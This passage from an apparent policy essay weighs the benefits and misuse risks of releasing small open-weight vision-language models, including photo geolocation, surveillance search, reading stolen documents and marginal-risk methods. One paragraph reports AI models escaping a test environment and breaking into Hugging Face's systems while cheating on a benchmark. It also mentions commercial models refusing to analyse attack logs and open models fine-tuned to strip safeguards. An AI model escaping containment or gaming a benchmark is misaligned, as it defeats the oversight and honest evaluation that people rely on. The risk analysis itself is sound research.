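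A provider can offer fine-tuning as a hosted service. This suits customers who are willing to upload their examples, but they lose the adapted model if the provider retires the original. Customers who download the weights can keep using the adapted model but have to maintain it. Neither option helps much with a language for which nobody has collected enough examples.

### Independent research

Outside researchers can study a hosted model by sending it questions. With the weights, they can also examine its internal calculations, remove parts, retrain it and repeat the same experiment years later. Ge and colleagues relied on this access for their scrambled-picture tests of public models, because they measured predictions that an API returning only finished answers would not have supplied.

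A developer could also allow such work without a public release by giving the weights to selected researchers under contract, which would be enough for many studies. But the developer would then be choosing who examines its model, and people it had never heard of would have no chance to find faults. Small models are especially useful to university groups that cannot afford many processors, though what these groups learn may not apply to the largest models, whose abilities cause more concern.

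### Dependence on a few companies

Hosted access can end quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

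The government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company complied but objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow finding. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the government lifted the controls less than three weeks later and that access began to return on July 1.

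Customers lost these models through no fault of their own, and a downloaded model would have kept working. This is a weaker argument for small models in particular, because Anthropic's other models stayed available, competitors had their own, and no laptop model could match the two that customers lost. A firm that used Fable 5 for difficult programming would have gained little from a 3B model on an office computer, but one that used it to read invoices could have switched that evening if it had already tested a local model for the job.

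Users of open models still depend on the companies that train them. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, expects open weights to make it easier for new firms to build applications, but notes that training the models still takes vast resources. Hedlin quotes a count in which the United States produced 59 significant AI models in 2025, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each.

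These companies can stop publishing whenever they like. The Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, so developers cannot plan around the next one. Many have turned to Chinese models, whose makers are subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. The institute proposes that leading American laboratories publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for limited protection from antitrust law. Without such a commitment, users can keep the models they have downloaded but cannot count on getting better ones next year.

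### The industry's case in 2026

Six weeks after the June directive, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies published a joint letter defending open weights. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models, a reasonable concern after what happened to Fable 5.

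Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without training their own or paying top prices for every task. Its signatories expect competition to lower costs and spread the gains, and they want customers to be free to leave a provider without losing what they have built. They concede that developers cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine.

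The letter contains no measurements of these benefits, and much of its case rests on the history of open-source software. The comparison with software works better for cost and competition than for safety. A programmer can read a faulty line of code and correct it, but nobody can read a model's billions of numbers that way. Correcting a model usually takes more training, and old copies remain in use.

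An incident that same month gives the defensive argument some support. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face asked closed commercial models to analyse the attack logs, but they refused on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself. Access to weights helped in this case, but the incident doesn't show that a small image-reading model could have done the same work.

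Many signatories would profit from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, and Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to customers who use open models. Liquid AI, Meta and Google publish open models, and LM Studio makes a program for running them. Anthropic, which did not sign, makes its money by selling access to closed models. Axios suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position, though Google and OpenAI both signed and sell mostly closed models. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason not to treat the 270 industry signatures as independent assessments.

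In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, urged US lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing benefits across many industries, including lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, had argued in August, in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), that companies save money when they can choose a suitable model for each task, and that students and workers learn by building with open ones. BSA's members, who include OpenAI and Microsoft (MLex, *US House AI framework draft offers 'strong basis' for talks, BSA says*), have a direct interest in keeping that choice of models.

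BSA wants governments to hold organisations responsible for how they use a model, however they obtained it. That could work for a bank or a hospital, which regulators can inspect. It would do little about misuse by an anonymous person with a laptop, and small models give far more such people access to the technology.

### The benefit of one more release

These arguments apply to open weights in general. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model has to ask what it would add to the models people can already download. The blind user, the law firm and the university group all have several small vision-language models to choose from.

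Tether's VisionPsy2-850M matches a Qwen model more than twice its size. Someone who already runs the Qwen model would gain little accuracy by switching, but someone with a cheaper phone might get that level of quality offline for the first time. A new model that needs as much memory as its rivals and does no better on any useful task would add very little, however popular it became.

Developers should estimate how many people a new model would reach and which tasks it would do noticeably better, preferably by testing the model with some of those people. The benefit of releasing it also shrinks as other developers catch up. If a similar model is likely to appear within six months, holding this one back for further tests would delay the improvement for users by at most six months.

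### People who had no say

When a thief uses a local model to read a stolen identity card, the card's owner has had no say in the decision to publish that model. The first three kinds of democratisation do not help the owner, but the fourth might. Its aim, as the Carnegie Council (2024) describes it, is to make sure that decisions about AI reflect the interests and preferences of the people they affect, which includes sharing the burdens as well as the benefits fairly.

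Victims have no say in the launch of a hosted model either, since the provider alone decides. But the provider can act on a victim's complaint afterwards, while the developer of a downloaded model cannot. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects to this loss of control, whereas supporters of open models welcome that no single company decides who may use a model or how. Without such control, a fraud victim can turn only to the police for help.

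Restricting a release also affects people who had no say in the decision, such as a blind person who would have used the model offline. A developer could consult disability groups and organisations that support victims of fraud and stalking, then publish the reasons for its decision. The consultation would have to take place before the release, while it could still change that decision.

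## Listing the misuses that image-reading models make easier

A developer who consults groups for victims of stalking or fraud has to tell them what the model might make easier. Someone could use it to work out where a photograph was taken, search pictures for a person, extract data from stolen documents, operate accounts by reading the screen, or get help with dangerous practical work. Sexual abuse imagery needs separate treatment because nearly all the statistics on it concern image generators.

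Researchers can measure whether a small model can tell where a photograph was taken, but they can rarely find out whether a stalker used such a model, because a copy that runs offline leaves no log outside the user's own device. Casper and colleagues say this makes the use and effects of open-weight models hard to track, so a lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that a misuse is rare. They do report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have identified some variants built for malicious tasks.

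### Working out where a photograph was taken

A photograph of a street can reveal its location even after someone has removed the coordinates from the file. The language on a sign, the road markings, the plants and the style of the roofs all narrow down where it was taken. Investigative journalists use such clues to verify pictures, and players of the online game GeoGuessr compete to identify places from them. A vision-language model gives some of this skill to people who have never practised it.

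*GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested small open models and large hosted ones on the same pictures. Its benchmark, GeoBench, has 512 ordinary photographs, 512 street panoramas and 118 satellite images, from 66 countries. (The paper also gives the satellite count as 108, but 118 fits its total of 1,142 and its percentages.) Every picture has at least a million pixels. The researchers removed famous landmarks, which are too easy to locate, and pictures with almost no clues, such as plates of food and plain indoor rooms. Accuracy on a person's whole photo album would probably be lower.

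Each model named a place as precisely as it could. Software converted each answer to coordinates and measured the distance to the true location. All the models could zoom in on details and search the web. The open models each have 7B parameters, which take up about 3.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so they fit on an ordinary laptop.

| Model | Access | Median error | Within 3 km | Right city, ordinary photographs |
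|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | hosted | 0.80 km | 64% | 78% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | hosted | 1.67 km | 58% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | hosted | 1.86 km | 55% | 68% |
| Seed-1.6-vision | hosted | 2.22 km | 54% | 73% |
| GeoVista-7B | open, fine-tuned for this task | 2.35 km | 53% | 72% |
| Thyme-RL-7B | open | 881 km | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | open | 2,210 km | 29% | 45% |
| DeepEyes-7B | open | 5,175 km | 27% | 43% |
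| Mini-o3-7B | open | 13,044 km | 10% | 16% |

General-purpose small models can locate some photographs accurately even though their median error is large. Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 29% of the pictures within 3 km, a little under half of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 64%. Its median error was more than 2,700 times Gemini's because it was wrong about more than half of the pictures, often by thousands of kilometres. The median therefore understates the risk to people whose photographs the model locates correctly.

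Fine-tuning closed most of the gap. Wang and colleagues made GeoVista-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 2,000 worked examples, then on 12,000 more images with rewards for correct answers. Training on the worked examples alone reduced the median error to 11 km. A developer who tested only the original Qwen model would have badly underestimated how accurate a user could make it.

GeoVista-7B may do less well on private snapshots. Its training images came from the same kinds of source as the test images, and it improved most on panoramas, where its accuracy at naming the city rose from 24% to 79%. On ordinary photographs, accuracy still rose from 45% to 72%.

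An error of 3 km is too large to identify someone's home, because a circle of that radius covers 28 square kilometres, enough for tens of thousands of homes in a city. The danger is greater when the searcher already knows the person's name, workplace or children's school and needs only the right district.

GeoVista's web searches also go through an outside company, so this method is not entirely private. But the company receives the text of each query, not the photograph, and a query about a shop's name looks innocent.

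#### Results on other pictures

Geolocation accuracy depends heavily on the kind of picture. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on several collections. On pictures resembling social media posts, most of which contain some text, GPT-4.1 placed 61% within 1 km of their true location. The open Qwen-2.5 models placed 36% with 72B parameters, 31% with 32B and 9% with 7B. All the scores on this collection are whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. The 32B model would fit on a top gaming card at 4 bits, and without any fine-tuning its owner could expect about half the accuracy of the best hosted model in the test.

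Two Gemma 3 models scored zero on the same pictures because they failed to give direct locations, but that result is a poor measure of their ability to identify places. In *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B named the right country for 64% of 500 GeoGuessr scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 69% and Gemini-2.5-Pro 91%, while three expert players scored between 90% and 97%.

Random street scenes are much harder to place precisely. In *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) showed models four views from each of 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities. They ran Geo-R1 7B, a small model specialised in this kind of reasoning, on a home computer's graphics card, a single RTX 5070 Ti. Its median error was 521 km. The hosted Gemini 3.0 Flash did better, at 119 km, but the hosted Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, at 1,115 km. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience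 of the game also did worse than Geo-R1, with a median error of 996 km, even though they could move around the scene.

Hosted models do far better when pictures contain more clues. *Not Where You Think* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km on the paper's own images and placed 58% of them within 25 km. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combined 500 questions about countries with 310 harder ones about exact places. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% overall, and the best open model, GLM-4.5V, scored 35%. Most of the other open models scored close to the 18.5% expected from guessing. Assessors who quote a model's error distance should state which pictures it comes from.

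#### Wrong answers and disguised photographs

Users of small models also have trouble telling a good guess from a bad one. Talreja and colleagues compared the models' explanations with reasons expert players wrote for the same scenes. Four small open models scored between 22 and 29 out of 100. A text model given the location but not the picture, which therefore had to invent its reasons, scored 18. The large hosted models scored 40 to 44, and the experts averaged 57 when compared with one another. A stalker who relies on a small model may therefore confidently go to the wrong place and endanger whoever lives there.

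People can protect new photographs to some extent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a method for altering a picture so that models misjudge where it was taken. On a small set of test photographs, GPT-5's median error rose from 5 km to between 32 and 79 km, depending on the version of the method. The share it placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 20% to 3% or less. GPT-5 is a hosted model, and these results might not carry over to a small open model that someone has fine-tuned. Photographs already online remain unprotected.

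Grainge and colleagues discuss stalking and surveillance as risks of this ability but do not document a case. The measurements make such misuse plausible on a laptop but don't show how often it happens.

### Searching photographs and camera footage

A vision-language model can search images for anything a user can describe in ordinary words, such as a green pushchair or two people arguing beside a car, whereas face-recognition software looks for a particular face. Somebody with a copy of a former partner's photographs could search them for new friends or regular habits. A landlord with access to a building's cameras could look for tenants' overnight visitors without watching hours of footage.

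Researchers already use open models to sort image collections for harmless purposes. Qian and colleagues started with 8,041 street images and kept 680 after using open-weight models to remove those that were too easy, such as scenes with national flags, and those with too few clues. Picking out flags in clear daylight images is easier than finding one person in dark or blurred footage, so this doesn't show how well a small model would work for surveillance.

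Slow processing is unlikely to prevent such misuse. Tether's VisionPsy2-490M answers a question about a picture in 2.9 seconds on a recent phone. At that rate, the phone could process 10,000 photographs in about eight hours, or check a frame from a live camera every three seconds. A gaming computer would be much faster.

Behaviour is harder to recognise than objects. A single frame of a man holding a bicycle doesn't show whether he owns it or is stealing it, and a small model may give a description that the picture doesn't support. How much such errors matter depends on the user. A stalker can glance through a hundred wrong matches to find the right one, but an employer who acted on every match would punish innocent people.

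Secret searches of this kind rarely leave evidence that outsiders can see. The victim might learn that someone copied the photographs but not how that person searched them. Proof that the searcher used a small model would probably have to come from the searcher's computer.

### Extracting data from documents and screenshots

A criminal who has stolen thousands of scanned passports, payslips or bank letters can use a vision-language model to extract the names and numbers. Ordinary text-recognition software can already read these, especially when every document has the same layout. A vision-language model helps most with mixed collections, because it can find a date of birth on an unfamiliar form or work out which number in a banking screenshot is the balance. It can't forge the documents, because that takes an image editor or generator.

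Small models read scanned office documents well, but this only roughly indicates how well they read identity cards, which have glare, holograms and tiny print. People can also improve a model's reading after its release. In *V-LUMEN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) added a separate visual memory to the open Qwen3-VL-2B and raised its accuracy on five tests that included charts and documents, without changing the original weights.

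Errors that would make a small model unsuitable for office work matter less to a thief. If a model reads only 63% of simple forms without a mistake, an accountant has to check every page. A thief with 1,000 stolen scans could use the 630 or so that the model read correctly and accept that some attempts with the others will fail.

Identity fraud is common and long predates these models, so fraud cases alone don't show that small models contributed. A bank that receives a false application sees the stolen details but not the software that extracted them. The evidence linking small models to this misuse is their measured ability to read documents. Their marginal risk depends on how much they add for a criminal who already has text-recognition software.

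### Operating accounts by reading the screen

Some models can use a website much as a person does. The model receives a screenshot and chooses an action, such as a click. Software carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot. This could greatly help people with limited use of their hands, but criminals could use it to run many fake social media accounts or to search a stolen email account for anything valuable.

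Mukherjee and colleagues' geography test happens to measure a simple form of this skill. In one version, models could turn and walk through Street View by choosing from nine actions, and got a new screenshot after each one. Gemma 3 27B, an open model that barely fits on a 24 GB gaming card when quantized to 4 bits, gave no invalid commands. Its median error was 402 km, compared with 755 km when it was given only four fixed views.

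The specialised Geo-R1 7B failed completely. It never moved from its starting point, and the software could not interpret 87% of its commands. This weakness probably comes from its training more than its size. GeoVista-7B is no bigger, and Wang and colleagues found that it made fewer faulty requests to its zoom and search tools as training went on.

Nine actions in Street View are much simpler than using a bank's website, with its menus, security codes and time limits. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that most models rarely corrected a bad first guess by exploring further.

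This misuse also leaves more evidence than the others. The model may run on a private laptop, but the account is with a bank, an email provider or a social network, which can see the logins and the pattern of clicks. That company can lock the account without knowing which model was used. A developer assessing this risk should therefore consider both how well its model reads a screen and how well these companies detect automated use.

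### Visual help with dangerous practical work

People following written instructions often fail because they can't tell what has gone wrong. A model that accepts photographs could point out the mistake in a half-finished piece of work, which could help somebody build a weapon as well as repair a boiler.

Epoch AI's test with photographs of partly assembled furniture is a harmless version of this task. The best scores rose quickly, but they don't show what a model that fits on a phone can do. Furniture also comes with clear drawings and standard parts. Faults in chemical or biological work may not be visible in a photograph.

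Small models also answer expert questions about images poorly and have little factual knowledge. Even with a manual or a search tool, a user would depend on the model's interpretation of the image, and bad advice could injure the user before anyone else.

These weaknesses are a reason to rank this misuse below document reading for today's smallest models. It still belongs on the list because the harm could be far greater and the weaknesses may not last. A developer can measure these weaknesses on harmless repairs and laboratory tasks without testing the model on a weapon.

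### Sexual abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds and works to remove child sexual abuse material, publishes the most widely cited figures on AI-made imagery. These figures cover models that generate or alter images and video, but not the use of models that read images.

In 2025 the IWF identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that realistically showed child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos made with video generators, up from 13 the year before. Analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos that were not AI-made.

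The remaining 4,586 were still images, which image generators produce. The IWF's latest figures, from October 2026, also count still images. IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512. The 2025 figure is slightly lower than the 4,586 implied by the March report, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison. The 6,310 images are not comparable with the 8,029 items for 2025, because that total includes videos.

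The trend is uneven. A 14% rise to 8,029 implies a total of about 7,000 in 2024, nearly all of them stills. The number of stills the IWF found therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos went from almost none to thousands. Videos rose sharply again in 2026. The IWF explains in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and that many more open-source video models became available in 2025. The counts show that generators cause serious harm, but they don't measure how much of this material exists.

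In the first half of 2026, young people in the UK submitted 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The images may have been made with image generators, "nudification" apps or ordinary editing software, so the figures don't show how many involved AI.

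An offender could use an image-reading model to sort or label a collection of this material. This is a realistic concern because small models can describe and sort lawful pictures, but the IWF's counts are not evidence of such use.

The same ability can help protect children. The digital fingerprints that companies use to detect abuse images only match copies of material already identified. A model that reads images could flag new material for a trained analyst and sort it by severity, which might reduce the number of distressing images the analyst has to view. An organisation that ran the model locally would not have to send illegal images to an outside provider.

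False alarms would limit this use. Suppose one picture in 100,000 on a platform is illegal, and a model wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. For every illegal picture, it would flag about 1,000 lawful ones, many of them probably family photographs of children at the beach. Such a model could be an acceptable first filter for a hotline that already receives suspicious material, but a platform that reported every flagged user to the police would do great harm.

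### Grading the evidence

In the table, "documented cases" means an organisation has recorded actual misuse. "Measured capability only" means researchers have tested models on the task or on a harmless version of it, and "conjecture" would mean the concern rests on reasoning alone. The grades are minimums, because police forces and companies may know of cases that would raise them. Where the tests are indirect, the table shows how the tested task differs from the misuse.

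| Misuse | Grade | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a photograph | Measured capability only | GeoVista-7B placed 53% of test images within 3 km; the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-7B placed 29% |
| Searching photographs or footage for people and behaviour | Measured capability only, indirect | Open models sorted thousands of street scenes; small models answer questions about single pictures in seconds |
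| Extracting data from identity documents and screenshots | Measured capability only, indirect | LFM2.5-VL-3B scored 91.1 on scanned documents, which were not identity cards |
| Operating accounts by reading the screen | Measured capability only, indirect | Gemma 3 27B navigated Street View from screenshots; Geo-R1 7B could not |
| Visual help with dangerous practical work | Measured capability only, indirect and not for small models | Open models of any size were about seven months behind the best at spotting furniture assembly mistakes |
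| Making sexual abuse imagery | Documented cases, for image and video generators only | The IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, and 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 |
| Sorting or labelling sexual abuse imagery | Measured capability only, indirect | Models can describe and sort lawful pictures; the IWF's figures do not cover this use |

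## Estimating how much risk an open release adds

A developer deciding whether to publish a model has to estimate its marginal risk, the harm it would add beyond existing tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed assessing it in six steps, separately for each misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who might attempt the misuse and with what resources.
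2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues based the steps on threat modelling in computer security. They checked seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse, and found that six had skipped or only partly covered at least one step. For example, a study might show that a model writes convincing phishing emails without checking whether spam filters would stop them. Its findings could still be correct, but the marginal risk would remain unknown.

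The method can give very different results for different misuses. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers had used other tools for this for years, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. They found considerable added risk in fake sexual images of real people. People had fine-tuned open image generators to depict particular individuals, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and there were documented victims. The judgement about software vulnerabilities needs redoing now that open models are only months behind the frontier in hacking skills.

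The method doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues also allow an open release to be compared with either the world as it is or the same model offered through an API, and these two baselines can lead to opposite answers.

### A million stolen photographs

Suppose a thief has copied a million photographs from strangers' online backups, 1,000 of which show an identity document. The thief works alone, owns one gaming graphics card, and can install software but not train a model. These numbers and the inputs below are illustrative.

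Without software, the thief could look through the photographs one by one. At two seconds each, this would take 556 hours, or about 70 eight-hour days, and copying out the details would take longer. Text-recognition software would replace most of this manual work but would miss some documents that are tilted, blurred or partly covered. Suppose it reads 500 of the 1,000 correctly.

At two seconds per image, a small vision-language model running day and night on one card would process the whole collection in two million seconds, or about 23 days. Two seconds is probably a cautious assumption, since one of Tether's models needs only 2.9 seconds on a phone. A card can also process several images at once, and *SmolVLM* (2025) reports speeds for such batches on consumer computers. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) measured the energy that vision-language models use on small devices with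 graphics processors, and found that most of it goes into writing the answer. With short answers, the run would use less energy and probably finish sooner.

The price of an API would hardly deter this thief. At 20 cents per million tokens and up to 3,000 tokens per photograph, a hosted model would cost at most $600, or less than a dollar per identity. Running a model locally on a 500-watt card would use about $56 of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The hosted model might also finish sooner, because a provider can process many requests at once.

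However, the provider can detect a thief who uses an API. It has an account, a payment record and perhaps a log of a million requests, and it can close the account partway through. The table shows how much this matters, assuming that the new open model reads 820 documents correctly, a model people can already download reads 800, and a stronger hosted model would read 900 in an uninterrupted ten-day run. At the end of each day, the provider has a fixed chance of noticing the misuse and permanently stopping it.

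| What the thief would otherwise use | Documents read | Added by the new open model |
|---|---|---|
| Text-recognition software | 500 | 320 |
| An open model already available | 800 | 20 |
| Hosted model, 1% daily chance of detection | 861 on average | −41 |
| Hosted model, 10% daily chance of detection | 586 on average | 234 |
| Hosted model, 50% daily chance of detection | 180 on average | 640 |

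The new model reads 820 documents in every row, but its marginal risk ranges from below zero to 640 documents. We don't know how often providers detect this kind of misuse. If they rarely notice it, a thief does better with the stronger hosted model, and publishing a weaker one adds no risk. If they usually notice it within a day or two, an open release removes an important protection.

A faster run makes a difference only if somebody would respond before a slower one finished. The running time is proportional to the number of photographs and the seconds spent on each. One card would take 23 days, and ten would take a little over two. Suppose the backup company discovers the theft after ten days and every victim immediately cancels the stolen documents. A thief with one card would have read 43% of the photographs by then. At half a second per photograph, the same card would have read them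 all in less than six days, before the theft was discovered. If nobody discovers the theft, the thief can wait 23 days.

Existing defences also reduce the harm from each document. A bank that asks for a second proof of identity can stop a thief who has only a picture of a passport. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists multi-factor authentication, which requires something beyond a password, among the ways to reduce account breaches. Backup services could also encrypt identity documents separately, and banks could stop accepting photographs of them. These measures would work whatever software the thief used, though that report found little evidence on how effective such measures are against AI-enabled harms.

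### Whether small models are too weak to matter

Supporters of releasing small models can argue that even much stronger ones give little help with the most dangerous tasks. The best evidence for this is a randomised trial in a Massachusetts laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. All had internet access, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

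The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone, without written procedures, on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

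Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or on any single task. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, that gap was wider and statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%.

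The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. So few people completed the core tasks that, even if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

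About 60% of the AI group uploaded pictures for analysis, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners may learn more from watching someone demonstrate a technique than from reading advice about a photograph.

Hong and colleagues did not test small open models. Those that run on phones are weaker than the hosted models in the trial, so they would probably have helped less. But Epoch AI's estimated lag of 6 to 12 months suggests that by the summer of 2026, a single gaming graphics card could run models about as good as those in the trial, at least on general benchmarks. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence about the best models people could run at home in 2026, but poor evidence about those of 2027. People may also have become better at using models since the trial.

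*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also recommends lighter oversight for releases well below the frontier, with simplified evaluation and self-governance by industry and the open-model community. It cites evidence that removing safeguards unlocks less additional dangerous capability in small models than in large ones. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open models and so has an interest in light rules for them.

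In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) likewise treat size as an imperfect but useful indicator of capability and risk. They note that some of the ten most downloaded open text models were about 400 times larger than others, and argue against judging them all by the same standard.

These arguments work well for misuses that require skill. They are much weaker for misuses that require volume, such as reading stolen documents. The harm that a release adds depends on four quantities multiplied together:

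*added harm = people who try × attempts per person × added chance of success per attempt × harm per success*

A model's ability mainly affects how often an attempt succeeds. Small models can raise the number of people who try and the number of attempts each person makes, because many people can run them and each can make as many attempts as the hardware allows. In the trial, a completion rate of 5% meant that almost everyone failed, but a thief who could read only 5% of the 1,000 identity documents would still have the details of 50 people.

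A developer therefore cannot use a model's small size as a general excuse to skip the risk assessment, though it can reasonably spend less effort on tasks that today's small models clearly fail.

### Whether misuse of hosted models makes openness irrelevant

People misuse hosted models too, so one could argue that publishing the weights adds little risk. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, because attackers can get around an API's safeguards. Tse and colleagues add that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the provider's fine-tuning service.

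Providers also struggle to recognise some misuse. Hotels, banks and car-hire firms have good reasons to read identity cards, and a thief's request may look just like theirs. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same problem with searches for software vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders carry out. A filter that refused every such request would mostly block honest customers.

Refusals are even less of an obstacle with open weights, because users can remove them cheaply. More importantly, a provider that hosts a model can detect misuse and withdraw access.

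A provider that hosts the model may notice a pattern that no single request reveals, such as a new account submitting a million family photographs from thousands of households. If the provider stops the run halfway through, about half the victims are safe from that attempt. Its records may also help the police identify the thief and warn the others. The thief could open another account, but would have to get past the same checks again. If the thief used a downloaded copy, the developer could not stop the run and would not learn that its estimate of the risk had been too low.

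The ability to withdraw a model matters most when a developer has made such a mistake. Wang and colleagues turned a mediocre open model into one that located photographs almost as well as the hosted models they tested. A provider that discovered such a weakness in its own service could restrict fine-tuning or replace the model. A very uncertain estimate is therefore a good reason to start with restricted access, provided the developer uses the delay to look for misuse.

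Detection protects victims only if thieves have to use the hosted model. In the photograph example, thieves who fear detection can already download a model that reads 800 documents, so withholding one that reads 820 would do little to stop them.

### Objections to the method

Critics distrust this kind of reasoning because every developer can use it in turn. Suppose regulators allow any release that lets the thief read fewer than 50 additional documents. Nine successive models that each add 20 would all pass, raising the total from 800 to 980. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open release against the previous one a "slippery slope".

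*marginal risk is bs*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that a developer can pass a marginal-risk test by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The essay also argues that a laboratory whose poor security might start a pandemic has no moral excuse in pointing to another that is just as careless.

One commenter replied that risks don't simply add up when a single dangerous system is enough to cause the harm. In the commenter's hypothetical example of human extinction, a third developer raised the probability from 86.4% to 89.3%, much less than the first developer did. The essay's author accepted that the original calculation was too simple. The commenter's reasoning also applies to the thief, who needs only one adequate model. It weakens the case against the tenth similar release, but it means the first developer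 to make an ability available on ordinary hardware adds most of the risk.

The second objection is that the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. If each new model is compared only with existing models, each can look safe while the total danger becomes unacceptable. The paper found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

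*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts judging a model by the risk it adds with the practice in most mature safety-critical industries, which judge systems by predefined criteria against a stable baseline. OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, after concluding from its own worst-case tests that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard was a "moving target" and that OpenAI applied it without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models without publishing comparable evaluations.

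Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, defend the general idea of marginal risk, partly because it is easier to measure than total risk. They are concerned about companies comparing themselves with competitors. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to such comparisons in some form. These comparisons could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

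They also question whether an equally capable rival really makes a new release harmless. For the risk of misuse to stay the same, three conditions would have to hold:

- Criminals know about the rival model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

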